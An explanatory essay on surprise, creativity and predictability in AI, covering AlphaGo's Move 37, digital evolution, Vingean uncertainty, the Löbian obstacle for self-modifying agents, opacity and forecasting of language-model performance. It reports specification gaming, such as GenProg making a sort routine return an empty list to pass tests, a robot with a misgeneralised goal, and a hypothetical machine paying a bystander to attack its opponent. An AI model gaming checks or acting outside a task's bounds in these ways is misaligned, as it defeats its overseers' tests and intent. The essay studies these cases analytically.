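The designers of a deterministic program can restart it from the same state with the same input and record every step that leads to the output. If that record counts as an explanation, no deterministic program can pass the test, however impressive its work. Adding random numbers makes no difference if the designers record those too.

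Defenders of the test can answer that a list of a trillion steps explains nothing to a human reader. But if an explanation has to be much shorter than the computation, some dull outputs become inexplicable. Nobody can explain the colour of the billionth centre cell of rule 30 without running the rule or using a record of an earlier run. The requirement of value excludes that cell, so much of the selection that the test attributes to inexplicability comes from value instead. The verdict may also change when somebody finds a simpler explanation, even though the program and its output stay the same.

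The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected instead that the test lacks clear, measurable parameters. According to R&D World, in his Lovelace 2.0 Test an evaluator sets constraints for the work and does not have to judge whether it is surprising. For example, she might ask for a story about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark. This test is easier to score, but a program can pass it with a story that surprises nobody.

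### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Experts normally make this kind of move on the third or fourth line, and some commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo included a neural network trained on human games to predict which moves a person would make. According to David Silver, who led the project, the network gave this move a probability of about one in 10,000.

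That probability corresponds to about 13 bits of Shannon surprise. But more than 300 points on the board were still empty, and the network probably assigned equally low probabilities to many of them. Most of those moves would have been terrible. AlphaGo used the network's estimates to choose which moves to examine first, then explored how the game might continue after each one. This search led it to choose a move that people would almost never have tried.

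The move fits Boden's definition, and it was exploratory, since the rules had always allowed it. Delacroix writes that no expert had anticipated its value and that it forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. It also resembles implausible utility, but the one in 10,000 figure cannot go directly into the formula, because it is the chance that a person would play the move, while the formula uses beliefs about how good the move would be. Spectators could have expected a surprising move without knowing which one, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued about highly skilled agents in general.

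Whether AlphaGo passes the Lovelace Test depends on what counts as an explanation. Its designers could look up the network's one-in-10,000 estimate and the search's evaluations. These explain how the program arrived at the move, but they are not the kind of strategic reason a Go teacher would give.

### Surprises in digital evolution

Evolutionary programs make many copies of a design, change the copies at random, and keep those that score best on a measure of value called the fitness function. If the random changes come from a pseudorandom generator with a stored seed, the whole run is deterministic and can be repeated. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which the results surprised the researchers who had written the programs.

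In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of legs, and scored well by falling over. When a rigid pole 20 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways, which averages a metre per second over ten seconds. Sims stopped this by letting the creatures fall and settle before measuring their speed.

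Another program, GenProg, uses evolution to repair faulty software and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers in the wrong order.

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft quickly but gently as they landed on a carrier and caught a braking cable. He got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The software produced a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

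Lehman and colleagues partly explain such surprises by the theorem that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The theorem seems unnecessary for these examples. Sims could have predicted the falling creatures with school physics, and anyone who had thought of the empty list would have known it would pass. These researchers had not considered the right possibility, much as Turing had not checked his voltages. Lehman and colleagues also warn that people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the result.

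All three results were new to the experimenters and surprised them, but their value depends on the standard used to judge them. They scored very well on the fitness function but were useless for the intended purpose. However, Feldt's result revealed a fault in his simulator, and his experiment led to work on using evolution to test software. All three results fail the Lovelace Test, because the researchers could easily explain them once they had looked.

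In a case from 2025, the score matched what the researchers wanted. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best versions. AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 multiplications if the entries are complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1. Other researchers soon found a version that does not need complex numbers.

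Anyone can verify that 48 multiplications are enough by multiplying out the method's formulas, even without a simple explanation of why it works, so there is no loophole like the empty list. The practical gain is small, but applying the method repeatedly to larger matrices increases it. Five rounds, enough for matrices with 1,024 rows, would need about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, though additions also take time. The result meets Boden's definition because it was new, improved on a figure that had stood for 56 years, and has some value.

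### Surprise and the effort to be original

Boden wrote in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. Delacroix answers no for present systems, based on how a surprise comes about. She calls a surprise trivial if it shows only that someone failed to predict or calculate something, and non-trivial if it makes people question their understanding of themselves or the world. She calls it co-produced if someone's effort to be original helped cause it. Turing's voltage was a trivial surprise and Move 37 was a non-trivial one, but Delacroix denies that Move 37 was co-produced.

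Delacroix argues that AlphaGo had only operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task unaided, like a pupil who has mastered long division. Creative autonomy requires being able to question and change the rules one has been given. To originate something, an agent must also understand what other people expect, so that it can challenge their expectations and still make sense to them. Delacroix therefore thinks Lovelace was right, and credits the Go experts with originating something because they saw what the move implied.

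Delacroix also argues that AlphaGo only found one of the many moves that the rules allowed. That argument would equally deny originality to human players. Lee won the fourth game after his own famous move, the 78th, which AlphaGo's network had also given about one chance in 10,000 of being played. If Lee's move was original and AlphaGo's was not, the difference must lie in the effort behind it, which we could not detect by measuring how surprising or useful the moves were.

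Delacroix's standard for originating something requires an effort to be original. Biological evolution makes no such effort, so by that standard it has never originated anything. Lehman and colleagues call evolution extremely creative because they require only that a result be original and effective.

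## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

A spectator who could not have predicted AlphaGo's 37th move could still have had good reason to bet that AlphaGo would win. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into a similar difficulty when he tried to write a story about a mind much more intelligent than his own. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

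*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI and mathematics, uses Vinge's name for the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play at least as well by making the same move. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so by building the program they gave up the ability to foresee its moves without a machine's help.

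This argument works only if the predictions cover every position the predictor might reach. Someone with a leaked list of Deep Blue's moves in tomorrow's game could predict all of them, but the list would be useless in her own games once an opponent played something different. Being as good as another player is also not enough to predict that player's moves, because two equally strong players often choose different ones.

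Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win and could expect it to beat most people. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's moves but confident of their result. As we become more convinced of a program's strength, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in the same position.

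Suppose there are 20 legal moves, as there are at the start of a chess game, and the observer gives each a 5% probability. Over 50 such turns she makes 1,000 forecasts, and exactly 50 come true because one move is played each turn. She is therefore calibrated about Deep Blue. She is also calibrated about RandomBlue, because it plays each move 5% of the time. She makes the same forecasts for both players' next moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

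She expects this because she believes Deep Blue's moves are good, whichever they turn out to be. If 4 of the 20 moves in each position are sound and the rest are blunders, Deep Blue will almost always pick a sound one. RandomBlue picks one with probability 1/5, so its chance of making ten moves without a blunder is (1/5)^10, or about one in ten million.

An observer who gives every move a 5% probability can't be surprised by any single move. Suppose a better player has narrowed Deep Blue's next move to two options. A quiet move would give it a 60% chance of winning. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the other move, a queen sacrifice, forces a win. If it doesn't, it is a mistake that leaves Deep Blue with only a 5% chance of winning. She trusts Deep Blue to have worked out which is true, so she gives the sacrifice a 5% probability of being played. For comparison, RandomBlue chooses this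 one move at random with the same probabilities, and Deep Blue then plays the rest of the game.

| Her estimate of the machine's chance of winning | Deep Blue chooses | RandomBlue chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 62% | 57% |
| After the quiet move | 60% | 60% |
| After the sacrifice | 100% | 10% |

If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, its opponent learns that the sacrifice works. If RandomBlue does so, she learns only which move it picked at random, and the sacrifice is still probably a mistake. An unexpected move should therefore lower her estimate of her chances against Deep Blue but raise it against RandomBlue.

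According to Arbital, a general reason is that Deep Blue plays a move only if it has calculated that the move is better than every alternative. The alternatives may be worse than the observer thought, but a move that beats all of them is more likely to be better than she thought.

This reasoning doesn't always hold. Suppose she is sure that a retreat would give Deep Blue a 40% chance of winning. A more natural move would give it 60%, unless she has overlooked a strong reply that would reduce this to 10%. She thinks there is a 5% chance that such a reply exists, and Deep Blue will retreat only if it does. Before the move she puts Deep Blue's chance of winning at 59%, and after a retreat at 40%, so the surprise is good news for her even though Deep Blue played the best move. Arbital's rule is more reliable when many moves looked better to her than the one Deep Blue chose, because she is unlikely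 to have misjudged them all.

### Beliefs whose consequences nobody has worked out

A perfect reasoner could not make the same forecasts about two chess players' moves and different forecasts about their results, because the result of a game depends only on its moves. She could multiply the probabilities of successive moves to get the probability of every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games that end in a win. If her move forecasts were the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, this would give them the same chance of winning. If she believed that Deep Blue would do better, she would have to change her forecasts of its moves.

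A real observer can't do this, because there are too many possible games. She knows the rules of chess but not which moves are good, just as someone can know the definition of π without knowing a distant digit. Her belief that Deep Blue finds good moves is therefore information that her 5% forecasts don't contain. If she could work out the consequences of every move, she would give the good ones higher probabilities, and RandomBlue would become a stronger player.

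Yudkowsky has also described a randomised player built from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. Readers have raised several objections, including that calibration is too weak and too fragile a standard. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time. A forecaster who always gives heads and tails 50% each is perfectly calibrated, but if she changes her forecasts to 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, she becomes badly calibrated, because the event she gives 49.9% happens 99% of the time. The two policies have almost the same average Brier score, 0.500 and 0.502, while a forecaster who gives heads 99% averages 0.02. This is a good reason not to judge forecasters by calibration alone, but it doesn't affect the comparison with RandomBlue, which requires only that the forecasts for both players are the same.

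Yudkowsky remarked that the randomised player would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make. Another objection was that a calibrated forecaster should give such moves almost no probability, so the randomised player should almost never make them either. This is correct for moves that the forecaster can recognise as dreadful, but she may be unable to tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones. If one sacrifice in 20 is sound and Kasparov plays the sound ones, she can give every sacrifice a 5% probability and be calibrated. The sacrifices that the randomised player makes will then be mostly unsound.

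One reader suspected that the randomised player was weak because it chose each move separately and so switched between plans. Another replied that most chess programs also start afresh each turn and play very well. A third reader imagined Kasparov supplying the probabilities for his own moves. A player that chose randomly according to those probabilities would easily beat most people, and it would play perfectly if Kasparov knew perfect play. Random selection therefore weakens play most when the forecaster cannot tell which moves are best.

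### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He calls such a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even when they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
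2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. This makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only a person who predicts every decision correctly. Someone who predicted all but one in a million would not contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance, but expects them to be especially limited for superintelligent systems in new domains.

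The third step is doubtful if the predictor can run the program slowly. A reader of Arbital's article suggested working through Deep Blue's calculations by hand on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years without a break to reproduce one second of its work. With unlimited time, she could predict every move exactly without understanding chess, so it seems odd to call her as smart as Deep Blue. One could reply that the person and the written program together play as well as Deep Blue. In that case, exact prediction requires superhuman chess skill only from the combination, and a person together with a fast enough computer already has that skill.

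Simple games are a problem for the fourth step. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Nobody can be better than she is, which is why Vinge's principle excludes domains where perfect play is possible. She may still be unable to predict a perfect opponent's moves, because every opening square leads to a draw with best play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that draughts is also a draw with perfect play, but their proof relied on computer calculations far too large for anyone to memorise. A program that uses those calculations can therefore surprise a person, even though the result of perfect play is known.

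Yudkowsky adds that a game is simple only while the players stay within it. A machine that could use its circuits as a radio might contact a bystander and pay him to punch its opponent.

The proof also depends on time limits. Suppose a machine thinks exactly as a human player does, but a thousand times as fast. If it spends one minute on a move, she needs nearly 17 hours to reach the same decision. She can't predict the machine or play as well as it does in a tournament, but she can do both in a game by post with several days for each move, if the machine still takes only a minute. Arbital's reader concluded that Vinge's principle applies to a machine that is merely faster only if there is a time limit.

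Vinge's principle is hard to dispute if both players have the same limits. Someone who can predict a stronger player's move in every position, using only the time and tools available in a game, can play as well as that player. The principle does not imply that an unpredictable agent must be more capable than its predictor. Yudkowsky notes that a program may search among possibilities people find hard to imagine and still be less competent than they are. Karl Sims's creatures surprised him by falling over, though they were not more capable than he was.

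### Knowing the goal and trusting the competence

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make it impossible for AI to be 100% safe. His proof doesn't establish this, because guaranteeing safety doesn't require predicting particular actions. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell the two apart by their moves and would make the same guesses about both. He answers that his belief is about the result of the game. He gives a high probability to the large class of final positions in which Kasparov has won.

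His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. If the route has ten junctions with three ways to go at each, there are 59,049 possible sequences of turns. The passenger may think them all equally likely, yet he is almost certain to arrive. To predict this, he doesn't need to know where the journey starts, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

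The prediction can fail if any of these is missing. A grandmaster teaching a child may want to lose, and a driver who wants to be on time but has never seen the city may arrive too late. Evidence that an agent is highly capable is therefore not enough to predict what it will bring about.

Readers of the essay objected that this kind of prediction is ordinary. People can predict that a pinball will eventually fall into the hole at the bottom, even though they can't predict its path. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

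The thermostat is a good comparison because it also acts on the difference between the present state and a target. It has a limited form of competence too, and will fail if the heater is too small for a very cold day. The pinball is different because, as one reader pointed out, someone who knows the probability of every bounce can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom. An observer of a chess game who knows her own probability for each of Kasparov's moves may still need to know that he is trying to win to predict the outcome.

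People can sometimes predict part of a result without knowing the final goal. Arbital gives the example of someone who finds an alien machine with superconducting cables. She could reasonably infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Yampolskiy quotes two writers who think some facts about a world with superintelligence are predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that competing agents would follow economic incentives, and that the values of a superintelligence would largely determine what the world becomes. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities, which requires no knowledge of anyone's goals.

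In an essay for an Open Philanthropy competition, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting a system's behaviour from its goals is often circular. If a system's goal is a summary of what it tends to do, we have to predict its behaviour before we can know the goal. If the system acquires its goal in training, we may misidentify the goal. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think its goal is to solve labyrinths, but when they release it with some red paint, it starts painting the ground red. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that writing a goal directly into a system would solve the problem, but they don't expect the most advanced systems to have such a goal.

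The objection is strong when a system faces an unfamiliar situation. It is weaker when the situation resembles earlier ones, because a summary of past behaviour can predict future behaviour without circularity. Kasparov's record supports a forecast that he will win his next serious game, but it would be weaker support for a forecast about a game with new rules.

They also argue that no simple method can predict whether an intelligent system's actions will be safe, because the system could use the method to learn the result of its own deliberation in advance, which they consider impossible. But an agent can often know something about its decision before making it. For example, a chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves is certain to make a legal move. The program can use this fact, but it still has to do all its usual calculations to choose a move.

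### Approving a successor

An agent that designs a better agent, or rewrites its own program, also has to judge something more capable than itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. The original agent cannot check what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor would not be any smarter. The original agent must therefore approve the design for more general reasons.

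Deep Blue's programmers studied how it searched for moves and concluded that it was trying to win. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a formal version of this reasoning as a rule that an agent should mention its successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every". Suppose a delivery company's program is going to replace itself with a better route planner. It needs to prove that, for every route r, if the new planner chooses r, then r avoids the weak bridge. It can prove this without proving that the new planner will choose a certain road on Monday.

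This becomes difficult when both programs rely on formal proof. Suppose the new planner chooses a route only after proving in a formal system T that the route avoids the bridge. The old program, which also reasons in T, can verify from the code that its successor works this way. To approve it, the old program must also establish that whatever T proves about routes is true. Löb's theorem, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states as follows, prevents this:

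$$T\vdash\bigl(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)\to\varphi\bigr)\;\Longrightarrow\;T\vdash\varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is the statement that T proves φ. By the theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves that φ is true if it is provable. The argument then runs inside T:

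1. If ψ is provable, then "if T proves ψ, then φ" is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ is provable, then the fact that it is provable is also provable.
3. Together these make φ provable, and by our supposition φ is then true.
4. So if ψ is provable, then φ is true. This is what ψ states, so T has proved ψ.
5. T can now prove that ψ is provable, and therefore φ.

If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that if "1 = 2" is a theorem of T, then 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 1 = 2, so it would be inconsistent. The old program can therefore safely use T's theorems about a route only if it can itself prove that the route avoids the bridge. It would have to check every route that its successor might choose, which Vingean reflection was supposed to make unnecessary.

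One solution is to give the old program a stronger system, T plus the assumption that T's theorems are true. The program can then approve a successor that uses T alone. But the successor lacks this assumption and cannot approve another agent like itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result as a sequence of agents with weaker and weaker theories, known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent that starts with three such assumptions, each covering the system below it, can approve a chain of only three successors.

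*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent believe its logic is sound without proving this in the logic. It could then accept proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic. A reader replied that adding this belief to the logic makes a new system, which still does not prove its own soundness. The proposal lets an agent trust a successor that uses the original logic, but not one that also believes the logic is sound.

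### Later attempts to avoid the obstacle

Researchers say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it will preserve it when they modify themselves or build successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) achieves a form of tiling with an unusual logic in which each agent can approve the next. The conditions for acting are effectively the same in each generation because they depend on numbers with no definite values, though they seem to become stricter. The paper describes a solution in standard logic as unlikely. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

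Other researchers use probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch tiling results for agents that choose the policy with the best expected outcome. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem is that if such an agent has consistent probabilities and knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

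This last condition removes much of the original problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent with unlimited logical knowledge can predict exactly what its future self will do just from knowing that it will act rationally. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an article on a personal website that has not been peer reviewed, tries to remove the condition using logical induction. It argues that the agent's apparent gains from modifying itself shrink to zero on average as it learns. Even if the argument is correct, a long-run average guarantees nothing about a particular change the agent is considering.

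Two papers accept limits on what an agent can verify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) argues that better tests cannot close the gap that self-reference creates. It proposes considering only a finite number of changes and limiting the computation used to evaluate each one. For example, an agent can compare two route planners on the same 1,000 deliveries, but this does not test them on the next delivery.

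*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) keeps formal proof but uses a separate program, called a gate, to decide which changes to accept. A person or a language model proposes a change and supplies a proof that it meets a stated requirement. The gate accepts the change only if the proof is correct. In Amin's demonstration, the system being modified is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the requirement is that existing programs keep their results. In the original interpreter, the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning because it uses the number 2 as an operation. The gate accepts a change that makes the expression mean 2 × 3 × 4, or 24, because 1 + 2 still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would then give 6.

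The gate does not need to predict what the person or language model will propose next, and checking a proof takes much less ingenuity than finding one. Nor does the gate need to prove its own soundness, because people decide in advance to trust it. In Amin's system, a change to the gate must pass another gate one level up, and she lists the theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions. The guarantee covers only the stated requirement, so a change could preserve every existing result and still make the interpreter too slow to use.

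Löb's theorem applies to agents that act on formal proofs, which most learning systems don't do. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out that a language model is not a set of axioms and has no well-defined formal consistency, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not apply to it directly. But a developer who replaces one model with a more capable one cannot list all the answers the new model will give, and usually has no proof about them.

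## Opacity: behaviour that repeats but is not understood

Developers can run a language model repeatedly even if they have no proof of how it will behave. After Thinking Machines Lab made its model perform additions in the same order on every run, the model produced the same text about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The engineers had every number the model used, but nobody could fully explain, in terms a person can follow, why it produced those words.

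Philosophers call such a system opaque. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly the parts that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. The program that prints L and H is opaque to an observer who sees only the letters, until she learns the rule. A weather simulation that performs a trillion additions is essentially opaque to any human being, because checking them at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

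What counts as relevant can also depend on the person. In Humphreys's example, one mathematician needs a certain step to justify a theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include. Humphreys adds that finding an exact formula for a simulation's result would remove the opacity, because nobody would need the long computation.

### Where opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A bank may keep its scoring program secret. It may publish the program, but most customers can't read code. Or the program may have learned from millions of past loans to combine thousands of variables in a way that even the bank's engineers can't explain. Publishing the program ends the secrecy, and training in programming helps customers read the code, but neither makes the learned combination understandable.

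Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), leaves aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asks what a skilled person with full access can know. Creel's answer has three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, for example that it sorts a list by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.
- Structural transparency is understanding how the code carries out that algorithm.
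- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

A programmer can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She may fully understand a sorting program but not know that a faulty memory chip changed one of the numbers during a particular run. Someone who asks a language model the same question twice, with sampling switched off, lacks run transparency if she can't see how the server grouped her requests with other people's.

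A program can lack functional transparency even when people wrote every line of it. Creel's example is a climate model that scientists have assembled over many years from separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, programmers add local fixes that have no basis in theory. These fixes may change what the whole model computes, so reading its official description is no longer enough to know exactly which algorithm it carries out.

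### Four combinations of opacity and predictability

Opacity and unpredictability are easy to confuse because both involve something an observer doesn't know. To separate them, suppose the observer has one minute to predict a machine's billionth output, which the machine itself will take much longer to reach.

| Machine | What she knows about it | Can she name the billionth output? |
|---|---|---|
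| A counter that adds 1 at each click | The whole rule | Yes |
| Rule 30, started from a single black cell | The whole rule | No, because nobody knows a shortcut to the centre cell |
| A sealed box whose lamp has lit on every third press of a button, 10,000 presses in a row | Nothing about the inside | Yes, if the pattern continues |
| A sealed box containing a good pseudorandom generator with a secret seed | Nothing about the inside | No, she can only guess |

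The table lists rule 30 as transparent in Creel's functional and structural senses. The observer knows the rule and can explain the colour of any cell from the three cells above it, even though she can't reach the billionth row in time. No human being could know every step of a billion-row run, but if transparency required that, a transparent process could never be unpredictable, because anyone who knew all the steps would also know the last one.

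### A complete list of weights

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums on to further layers. If a company publishes all the weights, the network is no longer secret, but it may still be opaque. Whether a list of weights is enough depends partly on the size of the network. Here is a very small one, with two inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1:

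$$h_1=\max(0,\,x+y),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x+y-1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1-2h_2$$

Anyone can try the four possible inputs and find that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For this network, listing every input with its output gives functional transparency.

Meta has published all 405 billion weights of its language model Llama-3.1-405B. Reading them at one a second would take nearly 13,000 years. A single weight also means little on its own. In the small network, for example, doubling both weights leading into h₁ and halving the weight leading out of it would leave every output the same. A network's behaviour depends on how its weights work together, which a list of them doesn't show.

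Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who made a similar point about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence from reading it.

Creel notes that a learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides training and one that training produces. Developers know the training algorithm because they wrote it. They can also record every intermediate number in a run, which gives them a good deal of run transparency. But they usually can't say what algorithm the finished network has learned. The weights let them predict the network's output by running a copy, but don't make the network much less opaque.

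### From average performance to a single answer

Anyone who lacks a copy of an opaque system, or the time to run it, has to forecast its behaviour from its record. For large language models, researchers learned early that some averages were easy to forecast. One is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during training and is essentially the average Shannon surprise of the next token. It falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers use more data, computing power and weights. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues contrasted this with specific capabilities, which developers could not foresee. They argued that the predictable fall in loss encouraged companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable capabilities made the consequences of releasing them hard to anticipate.

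A developer can accurately forecast a language model's average loss without foreseeing a new ability. Suppose a test text of a million tokens includes the answers to 100 sums. An early model gives each correct answer a probability of 1/1,024, which is a loss of 10 bits, while a later one gives each a probability of 1. The later model has learned to add, but its average loss is only 0.001 bits per token lower, so a developer who forecasts the loss to the nearest hundredth of a bit could miss the change.

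Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which answers 79.8% of the questions correctly on a well-known mathematics test. Someone who knows only this score can assign every question a 79.8% chance of a correct answer. Those predictions will be calibrated on that test, but they won't identify which questions the model will get wrong.

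The usual measure of that missing skill is the AUROC. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a random question the model got right a higher chance of being answered correctly than a random question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who gives every question the same chance scores 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions on scales from 0 to 5 or more. Each rubric covers the demand for one ability or field of knowledge, or another source of difficulty, such as the question's length. They added a 19th score for how hard the answer is to guess. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and in a sample its ratings mostly agreed with the consensus of five people. They then ran 15 language models on all the questions and, for each model, trained a simple statistical predictor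 to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the 19 scores alone.

They compared this predictor with two that used the wording of the question. One averaged standard numerical representations of the words, and the other was itself a language model trained for the purpose. The preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives these average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

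| Predictor's information | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Averaged words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text, read by a trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The last column gives results on benchmarks that were entirely left out of the predictors' training. The predictor that averaged words did slightly worse than chance there, so what it had learned did not carry over. The predictor with 19 scores also remained well calibrated, with probabilities off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

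The scores also help explain the forecasts. One of the 15 models can solve about half the questions that require level 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It correctly answers 90.5% of the questions on a school mathematics test, where the typical question requires level 2, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems at around levels 4 and 5.

Microsoft's web page on the ADeLe method reports about 88% accuracy in forecasting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC, not the share of forecasts that were correct. The AUROC was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks, and 0.852 and 0.843 on new ones. The difference between the two measures matters to a user, because someone who always forecast success for GPT-4o would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

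GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. This does not seem to be because it rated the questions itself, since the Llama model, which did not rate them, was almost as predictable. On new benchmarks, forecasts worsened most for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The shortage is probably worse for the much stronger models released since.

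### Predicting one attempt

Even with a forecast of how a language model will do on a question, it can be hard to predict the result of a single attempt, because a model that samples its words may succeed once and fail the next time. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examines this problem in coding agents, programs in which a language model works on a software problem over many steps. If a developer could tell from the early steps that an attempt was going to fail, they could stop it and start again.

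The success rate of other attempts at the same task predicted an attempt's outcome very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but it can't help with this decision. Suppose agents succeed in nine out of ten attempts at task A and one out of ten at task B. Forecasting a 90% chance of success for every attempt at A and 10% for every attempt at B gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Among the attempts at A alone, the AUROC is 0.5 because they all get the same forecast.

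*Continue or Restart?* therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A statistical model that used the first 20,000 tokens of each attempt had an AUROC of 0.50 over 38,447 such pairs, which is no better than chance. Predictors that were not tested might do better.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates the two questions in a similar way. It starts with a predictor that uses the results of the same model's earlier attempts at the same task, then adds data from the current attempt. Any improvement in the predictions shows what the current attempt reveals beyond those earlier results.

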